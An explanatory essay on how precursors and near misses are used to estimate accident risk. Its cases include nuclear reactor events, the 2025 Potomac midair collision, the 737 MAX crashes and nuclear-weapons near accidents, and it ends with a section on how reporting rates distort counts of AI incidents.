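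The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score, or the probability it added, is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000 it becomes a "significant" precursor. The Duane Arnold plant in Iowa came close to that threshold in August 2020, when a violent windstorm cut off all its outside power. The reactor shut down, and emergency diesel generators powered the cooling equipment until the grid connection returned the next day. The storm also washed debris into the plant's water supply, and the debris began to clog a strainer. The NRC gave the event a score of 8 in 10,000. The core was not damaged, but if the model is right, about one in 1,250 such events would damage it.

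The scores are useful for ranking events, but adding them up can overstate the accident rate. In one year, the 1,000 pressure vessels have about 90 jams in which the operator responds and ten in which the operator does not. Their scores add up to 90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.19, but the expected number of bursts is 0.1. The sum counts the same path to a burst twice, once when the controller jams and again when the operator misses the alarm.

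The scores also depend on the analysts' model. In the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. From these they estimated a rate of severe core damage between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, far above the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety institute, reviewed the same events but disagreed about how close each had come to an accident, and its estimate was about 30 times lower than Minarick and Kukielka's.

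### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. Although the system was losing water, steam forming elsewhere in it pushed up the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. The operators saw the level rising, concluded that there was too much water, and switched the pumps off.

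After about 20 minutes, the operators worked out what was wrong and closed a second valve behind the stuck valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so its fuel was producing little heat, and it suffered no damage. The NRC later estimated that the event had a 7 in 100 chance of leading to core damage.

Babcock & Wilcox also made the reactor at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 it was running at 97 per cent of full power when it lost its feedwater. The relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps because the pressuriser level was rising. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but, like the misleading lamp in the STPA example, it showed only that the valve had received no signal to stay open. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve, and about half the core melted.

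In February 1978, after Davis-Besse, the Babcock & Wilcox engineer Bert Dunn wrote a memo warning that operators could uncover the core by switching off the pumps too early. He asked for new instructions for all the plants with these reactors, but the company had not sent them by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. Leveson quotes Herman Dieckamp, the president of the utility that owned Three Mile Island, who later called the poor "experience feedback loop" a significant reason why the plant was vulnerable.

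Dunn could see what had to change without estimating a probability. Early risk assessments largely left out cases in which operators switch off equipment that is working, so an analyst who relied on those models would probably have scored the Davis-Besse event too low. The event was valuable mainly because it exposed a path to an accident that was missing from the models.

### Extrapolating from traffic conflicts

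Some road engineers try to estimate the chance of a crash at a junction directly from near misses, because they have no event tree for it. They film the traffic and measure the time between one car leaving a spot and another arriving there on a crossing path. A gap of zero means a crash. Short gaps become rarer as they get shorter, and the engineers extend this trend to zero.

They do this with extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large or small values. For many kinds of data, the values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follow roughly the same family of curves. Suppose that engineers record every gap shorter than 1.5 seconds. The share of these gaps that fall short of the threshold by more than y seconds is about

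(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) determines how slowly the extreme cases die out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A crash happens when y reaches 1.5. With σ = 0.15 seconds and 20 short gaps a day, the formula gives:

| ξ | Chance that a short gap is a crash | Crashes expected |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | none, ever |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | one every three years |
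| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | seven a year |

The three curves look similar over most of the observed gaps, and a few days of video cannot reliably tell them apart.

In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tested the method on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They predicted the number of crashes from video, without using crash records, and then compared the predictions with those records. At 7 of 12 junctions, the prediction fell within the confidence interval based on the crash records. They attributed much of the error to short observation periods. This is a modest success, because confidence intervals for rare crashes are so wide that a prediction can easily fall within them.

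The method also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of an ordinary near miss. This is reasonable if crashes happen because drivers who see each other sometimes misjudge the gap. But if most crashes involve a driver who never saw the other car, the near misses come largely from a different group of drivers, and the curve may give the wrong answer even with years of video.

### The Washington collision

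On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), reconstructs the accident and examines the years of near misses before it.

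The helicopter's pilots were on a training evaluation and were using night-vision goggles. They were following Route 4, a charted helicopter route that ran along the river's east bank and beneath the approach to runway 33, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew farther out over the water. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying within the route's altitude limit kept them clear of airliners.

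One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners, which used separate radio frequencies, so the two crews could hear the controller but not each other. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked the jet's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, which would leave more time for departures from runway 1. The captain was reluctant but agreed.

Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording. The instructor pilot replied that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for watching another aircraft and keeping clear of it. The controller approved. It was dark, and the jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south. The NTSB concluded that the instructor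 had not positively identified it.

An alert sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again reported the jet in sight. The jet's collision-avoidance system had announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but its crew did not notice the helicopter until about one second before impact. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the helicopter route's altitude limit. The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far off their altimeters could be.

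In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first blames the Federal Aviation Administration for placing the route there, not reviewing it regularly and not acting on warnings. It also blames the airport's heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower's workload and the Army's omission about altimeters.

### How many close encounters?

In March 2025, the NTSB announced that there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters near the airport in just over three years. Michigan Public's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025) quotes its chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the FAA could have used the same data. Later estimates conflicted with the first ones, and the NTSB set up a group to sort them out, as Price (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US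 Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The table shows the main counts:

| Source of the data | What counts as an event | Period | Events | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA data-sharing programme | Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 ft vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| The same programme | Within 1,500 ft sideways and 200 ft vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
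| A second radar database | Within 1,000 ft, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 only | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 4,067 | 65.6 |
| The same database | Within 500 ft, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 only | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 348 | 5.6 |
| Airlines' flight recorders | A helicopter set off an order to climb or descend | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | A close call with a helicopter | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |

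The monthly figure therefore ranges from 1.5 to 390, mostly because the definitions differ. (The averages for the second radar database also look doubtful. At 65.6 a month, 4,067 encounters would take 62 months, but the stated period is 86 months long, which would give 47 a month.)

The data-sharing programme's analysts also counted 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings in the same 39 months. About one in 62 involved an event by the widest definition, and one in 11,000 by the narrowest. Without visual separation, controllers would have had to keep these aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. In all 15,214 events the aircraft were closer than that, which is legal if the pilots are watching the other aircraft, but the radar data do not show whether they were. The large count therefore mainly measures how much the airport depended on pilots seeing each other.

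The 85 closest events allow a very rough estimate of the collision risk. Suppose that all separations within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically were equally likely. The two aircraft are large enough to touch if their centres pass within about 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. The chance of that is 65/1,500 × 20/200, or about 1 in 230, so 85 events in 39 months would mean a collision about every nine years.

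The real collision rate was probably lower than one every nine years. The helicopter routes had been on the chart since 1986 with no major change, and at that rate about four collisions would have happened by 2025. Traffic may have been lighter in the past, and pilots who see each other steer apart, so they collide less often than chance would predict. But even a rate ten times lower would have been a strong reason to move the route. The calculation needs only radar data that the FAA already had, but its assumption about chance is a guess, and a different assumption could change the answer severalfold.

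### Missing data near the runway

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that gives the crew a traffic advisory when another aircraft is close, and a resolution advisory when they must climb, descend or level off. When an airliner is descending, the system stops giving resolution advisories at 900 feet above the ground. Designers chose a limit of this kind partly because aircraft waiting on the ground used to set off false advisories. Newer equipment can recognise aircraft on the ground, but the limit has not changed.

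The limit removed both a barrier and a source of data on the last part of the approach, where Route 4 ran beneath the jets. Analysts used the orders to find dangerous airspace, but they had none from there. Traffic advisories continue at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them for analysis. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, required its pilots to report orders but not traffic advisories.

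The FAA's data-sharing programme had identified some risk near two bridges further from the runway, but this method could not reveal the risk close to the runway. By this measure, the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationwide. The FAA's other routine checks had not flagged the airport either, because they combined all kinds of traffic without separating out helicopters.

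The NTSB also simulated the accident with a newer collision-avoidance system. When the system could give orders down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent.

The Army did not know how often its helicopters broke the altitude limit because it did not collect flight data from them to check how they were flown. In 13 months of radar data, about half of the 523 flights on the northern part of Route 4 were above the limit at some point.

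### Warnings that changed little

The alert in the Washington tower was real, but the controllers heard alerts all the time. During the half-hour before the collision, an alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio calls. The system uses three methods to detect conflicts, but the alert looks and sounds the same whichever method triggers it and however serious the conflict is. The NTSB cites a 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of 607 such alerts were nuisance alerts. When controllers did act on a conflict, they had usually done so before the alert went off. The Washington controller responded fairly quickly, after about six seconds, but asked a question and gave an instruction to pass behind without warning either crew that a collision was imminent.

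A nearly identical event had happened in daylight on 24 May 2013. FlightGlobal's *E170’s near-collision with UH-1N foreshadowed fatal Washington accident* (2026) describes how a regional jet was circling to runway 33 while a military helicopter flew along Route 4. The controller told the helicopter crew to keep the jet in sight and pass behind it, and the crew agreed. The two aircraft came within 0.18 nautical miles (about 1,100 feet) of each other, both at 400 feet, before the jet's crew turned away. The FAA's database lists the event as "critical".

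Controllers at the airport formed a working group in response and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. Members told the NTSB that they never got a formal answer, although one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the collision later happened. The FAA refused because its charting rules use the term for places on the ground. FAA rules also called for annual reviews of the routes, but the agency could not produce records of any.

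The FAA also had an automatic system for flagging risky encounters, which produced 874 reports about the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, largely because they were checking whether anyone had broken a rule. A very close pass might not break any rules if both pilots had agreed to visual separation.

### Who reports, and to whom

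Pilots and controllers have to notice a near miss and be willing to report it. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that aircraft often came too close without anyone filing a report, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower look bad. She said she had faced retaliation for raising the problem. Some other staff would speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. Current controllers, however, said they felt comfortable reporting. Staff had filed 520 voluntary reports about the airport in under 13 years, but only 26 concerned close calls between airliners and helicopters.

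The Army's database contained no near misses around the airport. Anyone who took this at face value would have judged the helicopters safe. Any collection of voluntary reports, including AI incident databases, can mislead in this way because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them.

The reports that did exist were scattered. PSA had no access to the radar measurements, and helicopter operators usually did not know that they had triggered orders in an airliner's cockpit. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

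The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. A year after the collision, Homendy told the US Senate that the agency still had no simple definition of a close call (FedScoop, *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA crash*). The NTSB considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, *NTSB*, 2026). In November 2026, a National Academies report warned of continued safety risks at the airport and called for stronger oversight (Ryan, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, 2026).

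### Why a near miss can reassure people

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports an experiment in which participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped disaster only by luck in a third. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed, although the decisions were the same in every version.

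In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone knew the odds of damage. Those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. They understood the odds but felt less endangered by them.

The participants knew the odds, so the earlier storms should have made no difference. A run of safe passages is some evidence for people who do not know the odds. An organisation usually has only a rough idea of them, but it can learn little about a rare disaster from a few dozen lucky escapes.

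The way people describe a near miss also affects how cautious others are afterward. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin asked people to make decisions about approaching hurricanes. Those who learned only that earlier storms had done no harm took fewer precautions. People were more careful when the description included a detail showing how close the storms had come to causing harm. These decisions were mostly hypothetical, but a company can easily apply the result by stating in each near-miss report what would have happened if the last barrier had failed.

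An Army instructor pilot interviewed in the Washington inquiry had flown Route 4 about 200 times and had met traffic landing on runway 33 fewer than ten times. Whenever he was nearing the approach path of a landing aircraft, the tower asked him to wait. He told investigators that a conflict there had "never even crossed his mind". The tower's caution had kept him safe, so his experience reassured him instead of teaching him that the route itself did not ensure his safety.

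### When precursors are a good guide

Precursors are most informative about barriers that engineers can test separately. If a plant's relief valve opens after an operator misses an alarm, engineers can look up how often such valves stick and calculate how likely the vessel was to burst. In Washington, the last barrier was a pilot's eyesight at night, and nobody reliably knew how often it would fail.

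Near misses and precursors also work better as substitutes for accidents when the system changes slowly. Leveson explains that airliner and reactor designers have learned effectively from past failures because their basic designs change little from decade to decade. Her counterexample is a Titan IV rocket that put a military satellite into a useless orbit in 1999. The risk analysts had considered only problems from earlier launches, so they rated the preparation of the software's constants as low risk because it had never caused trouble. A mistake in that step cost an $800 million satellite and a $433 million launcher.

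A change in the number of recorded near misses is hard to interpret. If the number falls by half, the system may have become safer, staff may have stopped reporting, or the events may have moved to a place where nobody records them. Analysts can check by comparing voluntary reports with automatic records such as radar. If the reports fall and the radar count does not, the system has probably not become safer.

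A single precursor can justify a repair when it reveals a specific defect. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The crew landed the plane, and nobody died. The manufacturer and the FAA settled for modest changes to the door. In 1974 the same kind of door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board were killed. The Windsor flight had already shown which part could fail and how that could bring down the aircraft, even though one incident was not enough to calculate a useful accident rate.

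## What one accident can teach

In late 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and American regulators had to decide what to do after a single event, as they had with the DC-10's cargo door. Within weeks they knew roughly what had gone wrong, but not how often it would happen again. They calculated the risk of further crashes and let the aircraft keep flying, and another 737 MAX crashed three months later.

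### The automatic trim on the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how it worked. MCAS was active when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle reading from a single sensor was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

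Boeing had to rate how severe a false activation of MCAS would be. It chose "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it at once, as FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume. Boeing also tried the failure in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would, but did not simulate a cause, such as a broken sensor. A broken sensor would also have triggered the stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator therefore did not have to diagnose several problems at once, as a real crew would.

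FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

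On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same false reading. Their captain eventually cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed. He told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts. Indonesia's final accident report found that the maintenance log had no record of the shaking column or the runaway stabiliser checklist the crew had used, so the next crew did not know about either.

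### A forecast of 15 crashes

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive. If a faulty sensor pushed the nose down, pilots were to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. FlightGlobal notes that the directive did not mention MCAS.

On 3 December, FAA analysts projected 15.4 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if pilots had the directive but Boeing never changed the software. They assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the other 99 were expected to react within ten seconds. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.

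The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to have ready by July 2019. In their report, the House committee's Democratic staff call this gambling with the public's safety. Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, said the calculation was meant to show how quickly the agency should require a fix.

The FAA's numbers make the decision easier to understand. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes would be one per 9,350 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate 233 aircraft-years. On these assumptions, the chance of a crash before the fix was about 1 in 40.

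That answer depends almost entirely on how often pilots fail to handle the malfunction. If half of all crews failed instead of 1 in 100, the expected number of crashes before July would be 50 times higher, or 1.25, and the chance of at least one would be about 70 per cent. The FAA had very little evidence about the true rate. Two crews had faced the malfunction and one had crashed, which had only a 2 per cent chance if crews failed 1 time in 100. Neither crew had seen the directive, but nobody had measured how much it would help.

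On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the directive required, but the nose was already trimmed down and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim commands, which suggests somebody had turned the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March.

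The FAA's calculation had treated each crew as either complying or not. But the Ethiopian crew complied late and then apparently stopped, perhaps because they could no longer hold the nose up.

### The rate and the mechanism

The Lion Air crash was weak evidence of how often a MAX would crash. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports an industry estimate of about two fatal crashes per million flights by the time of the grounding, compared with one per 10 million for the previous model. Two crashes at that rate imply about a million flights. If half of them came before the Lion Air crash, one crash in half a million flights gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 11 per million, so the MAX could have been anywhere from twice as safe as the previous model to a hundred times as dangerous.

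The second crash made chance a less likely explanation, because an aircraft as safe as the previous model would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more fatal crashes in a million flights.

Investigators understood the mechanism from one crash. The flight recorder showed that a single false reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and every MAX had the same software. Dickson later told Congress that by the time of the November directive, the FAA had already decided to require a design change. But in February 2019, FAA officials described the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". They could not have known that from one crash, and the mechanism gave them good reason to expect more crashes.

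The mechanism did not show how often the sensors would fail in this way or how often crews would lose control. Maintenance records could have helped with the sensors. For the crews, the FAA could have asked a few dozen airline pilots to fly the failure in a simulator with all the alerts sounding. If 1 crew in 100 loses control, the chance of seeing two or more do so among 30 crews is less than 4 per cent, so a small trial would have exposed an estimate that was badly wrong.

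### Learning from samples of one or fewer

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations can learn more from a rare event. They can study it in more detail, interpret it from several points of view, and also consider events that nearly happened or that people can only imagine. The paper treats an actual event as one draw from the many that could have happened, so an organisation that studies only the actual outcome will learn too much from details that were due to chance.

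The Lion Air crash is one event in accident statistics, but the flight recorder captured more than 20 nose-down commands and the crew's response to each. These responses are not independent, since the same tired and confused people made all of them. They still show that a crew could counter MCAS many times without recognising a runaway stabiliser.

People also interpreted the same facts differently. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS did not depend on a single component, because "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official answered that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". Together, these statements show that Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots as a barrier against MCAS failures, although Boeing had not told them what they were supposed to guard against.

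The earlier Lion Air flight is what March, Sproull and Tamuz call a near-history. The aircraft and the fault were the same, but the crew was different and everyone survived. Analysts could then imagine variants in which the sensor error is larger, the aircraft is lower, or the pilots cut power to the trim motor only after the aircraft is trimmed far nose-down. The last variant resembles what happened in Ethiopia.

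March, Sproull and Tamuz distinguish between a lesson that everyone in an organisation shares and a lesson that is correct. These methods do not guarantee a correct one, and an organisation can easily agree on a lesson that is wrong. Boeing and the FAA, for example, wrongly agreed that trained pilots would handle the failure. Detailed study can make this worse, because a long account of one accident contains enough facts to support several explanations.

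### Knowing how it ended

The variant that resembles the Ethiopian crash is easy to pick out once we know about the crash. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in 1975. His participants read about an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told only some of them that one of the four had happened, and asked those participants to judge the probabilities from the description alone.

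People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, compared with 57 per cent among those told that the British had won. People falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a probability of 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who were not told an outcome. In further experiments, people who knew the outcome were asked to answer as if they did not, but they still overestimated what they would have known and what other people had known.

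Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to remember their predictions, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Hindsight affects any judgement of the FAA's decision. The ten-second simulator test looks like an obvious warning now, but the FAA apparently did not have it in December 2018. A fairer criticism uses only what the agency knew then: the aircraft relied on one sensor, MCAS acted repeatedly, and one of two crews had crashed. Those facts were enough to make the 1 in 100 figure doubtful, though not to make a second crash within months look certain.

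It would also help to know how often similar calculations predicted crashes that never happened. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said that analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. The MAX forecast was unusually bad by that standard, though a forecast of ten crashes would also have been worrying.

### Where investigators stop

Every cause has causes of its own, so investigators have to decide where to stop. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that they tend to stop when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix. For the MAX, each stopping point leads to a different repair:

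| Where the inquiry stops | The repair |
|---|---|
| The sensor gave a false reading | Mechanics replace the sensor |
| The crew did not follow the right checklist | Airlines retrain their pilots |
| MCAS relied on one sensor and acted repeatedly | Boeing compares two sensors and limits MCAS to one push |
| The simulator tests left out the other alerts | Manufacturers test pilots with every alert the failure would cause |
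| The FAA accepted assumptions about pilots without testing them | The FAA requires a tested method of predicting how pilots respond |

Applying only the lesson in the first row would have protected one aircraft. The November directive belongs to the second row. The NTSB drew the lessons in the last two rows after the Ethiopian crash, and asked the FAA to apply them to every type of airliner it certifies. It cited the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus in the Atlantic, where a stream of failure messages had also kept the crew from working out what was wrong.

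Deeper causes apply to more future accidents, but the evidence that they caused the accident under investigation is weaker. The House committee also cites commercial pressure and the FAA's closeness to Boeing. These probably mattered, but investigators cannot rerun the MAX's certification under a more independent regulator, and many aircraft that came out of the same system have not crashed. In its report on the Washington collision, the NTSB accepted this trade-off and put the placement of the helicopter route ahead of the crew's errors.

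A repair can also be too specific to the last accident. After hijackers took over four airliners on 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus locked the captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they contributed to, since they may have deterred hijackings that we will never hear about. But the designers had to weigh the risk of an attacker outside the cockpit against the risk of one inside it, and their most recent disaster had involved only attackers from outside.

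Engineers can test a repair by imagining a dozen ways the accident might have gone differently and counting how many the repair would have stopped. For example, replacing the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft would not have stopped any variant in which another aircraft's sensor fails.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that repairing some systems after accidents will never make them safe enough. He wrote the book partly in response to Three Mile Island.

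Perrow sorted systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft are both complex and tightly coupled.

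Small failures happen in every system. In a complex one, two or three sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the operators don't understand what they are seeing. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work it out. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Learning from accidents is a poor way to make a system safe, partly because each accident reveals only one dangerous combination of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but if even 1 in 1,000 of the groups of three is dangerous, finding them all this way would take about 160 disasters. A repair removes the combination that caused the accident, but it may also add a safety device, which creates new combinations.

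Perrow thought that better management could not solve the problem either. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to improvise when something strange happens, but in a tightly coupled system they must follow a prescribed response immediately. An organisation cannot fully provide for both. He concluded that the world should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because their accidents could be catastrophic and alternatives existed.

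Critics object that complexity and tight coupling are hard to measure, so people may call a system complex only after it has had a puzzling accident. Airline safety is also difficult for Perrow's theory to explain. He placed aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly over the decades. Airlines fly so often that they find many dangerous combinations of failures through near misses, before they cause accidents. This is much harder for the owners of a few hundred reactors.

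The MAX crashes also fit Perrow's theory only partly. He distinguished accidents caused by unforeseen interactions from those in which one component fails and the consequences are ones engineers could have predicted, and he thought the predictable kind was more common. A broken sensor that leads to a false command is predictable. The way the alerts confused the crews was closer to an unforeseen interaction, but Boeing could have discovered it in an afternoon in the simulator.

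### The high-reliability reply and Sagan's test

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. One was the crew of an American aircraft carrier, who launched and landed jets at short intervals on a crowded deck that carried fuel and bombs. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt a landing if they saw something dangerous. The crew normally followed a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. This was an answer to Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine central control with improvisation.

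*A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005) reviews the theory under four headings: agreement that safety comes first, control that is both central and local, constant learning, and heavy use of redundancy. An organisation can learn from drills and small mistakes without waiting for a disaster. Marais concludes that both this theory and Perrow's offer useful insights but have serious limits as a basis for assessing risk.

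Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American military's handling of nuclear weapons because it looked like a success for high-reliability theory. The forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and they had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Serious near misses even there would be evidence for Perrow's theory.

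Sagan found many near-accidents in declassified records and interviews. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway by driving towards them and flashing his lights.

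Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida, and commanders learned that the report was false when no explosion followed. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a real satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan emphasized cases where a safeguard created the danger. In the 1960s, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or the equipment had failed. In January 1968 the B-52 caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, as they expected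 to in a Soviet attack.

Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame often kept the military from learning from such events. He concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's view more than that of the high-reliability researchers.

The test is inconclusive. Each of these incidents ended safely, and a defender of the high-reliability view can say that the officer in the car was the kind of alert, independent person the theory describes. Sagan also listed incidents without a count of the alarms, alerts and flights that had gone normally. But the record of about 80 years without an accidental nuclear explosion is weak evidence too, because by the rule of three it shows only that the rate is probably below one every 27 years. Sagan's cases are most convincing as evidence that an extra safeguard can open a new path to disaster, which one well-documented case is enough to establish.

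### Counting AI incidents

Records of AI incidents are useful in much the same way. The AI Incident Database, which collects mostly press reports of harm involving AI, listed about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Readers can use it to learn how a driverless car dragged a pedestrian or how a fraudster used a fake voice. People also want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous, which is a question about a rate.

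A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that AI agents carry out a million tasks in one year and 10 million in the next:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 30 |
| Database incidents per million tasks | 10 | 3 |
| Share of incidents that anyone reports | 50% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 300 |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 20 | 30 |

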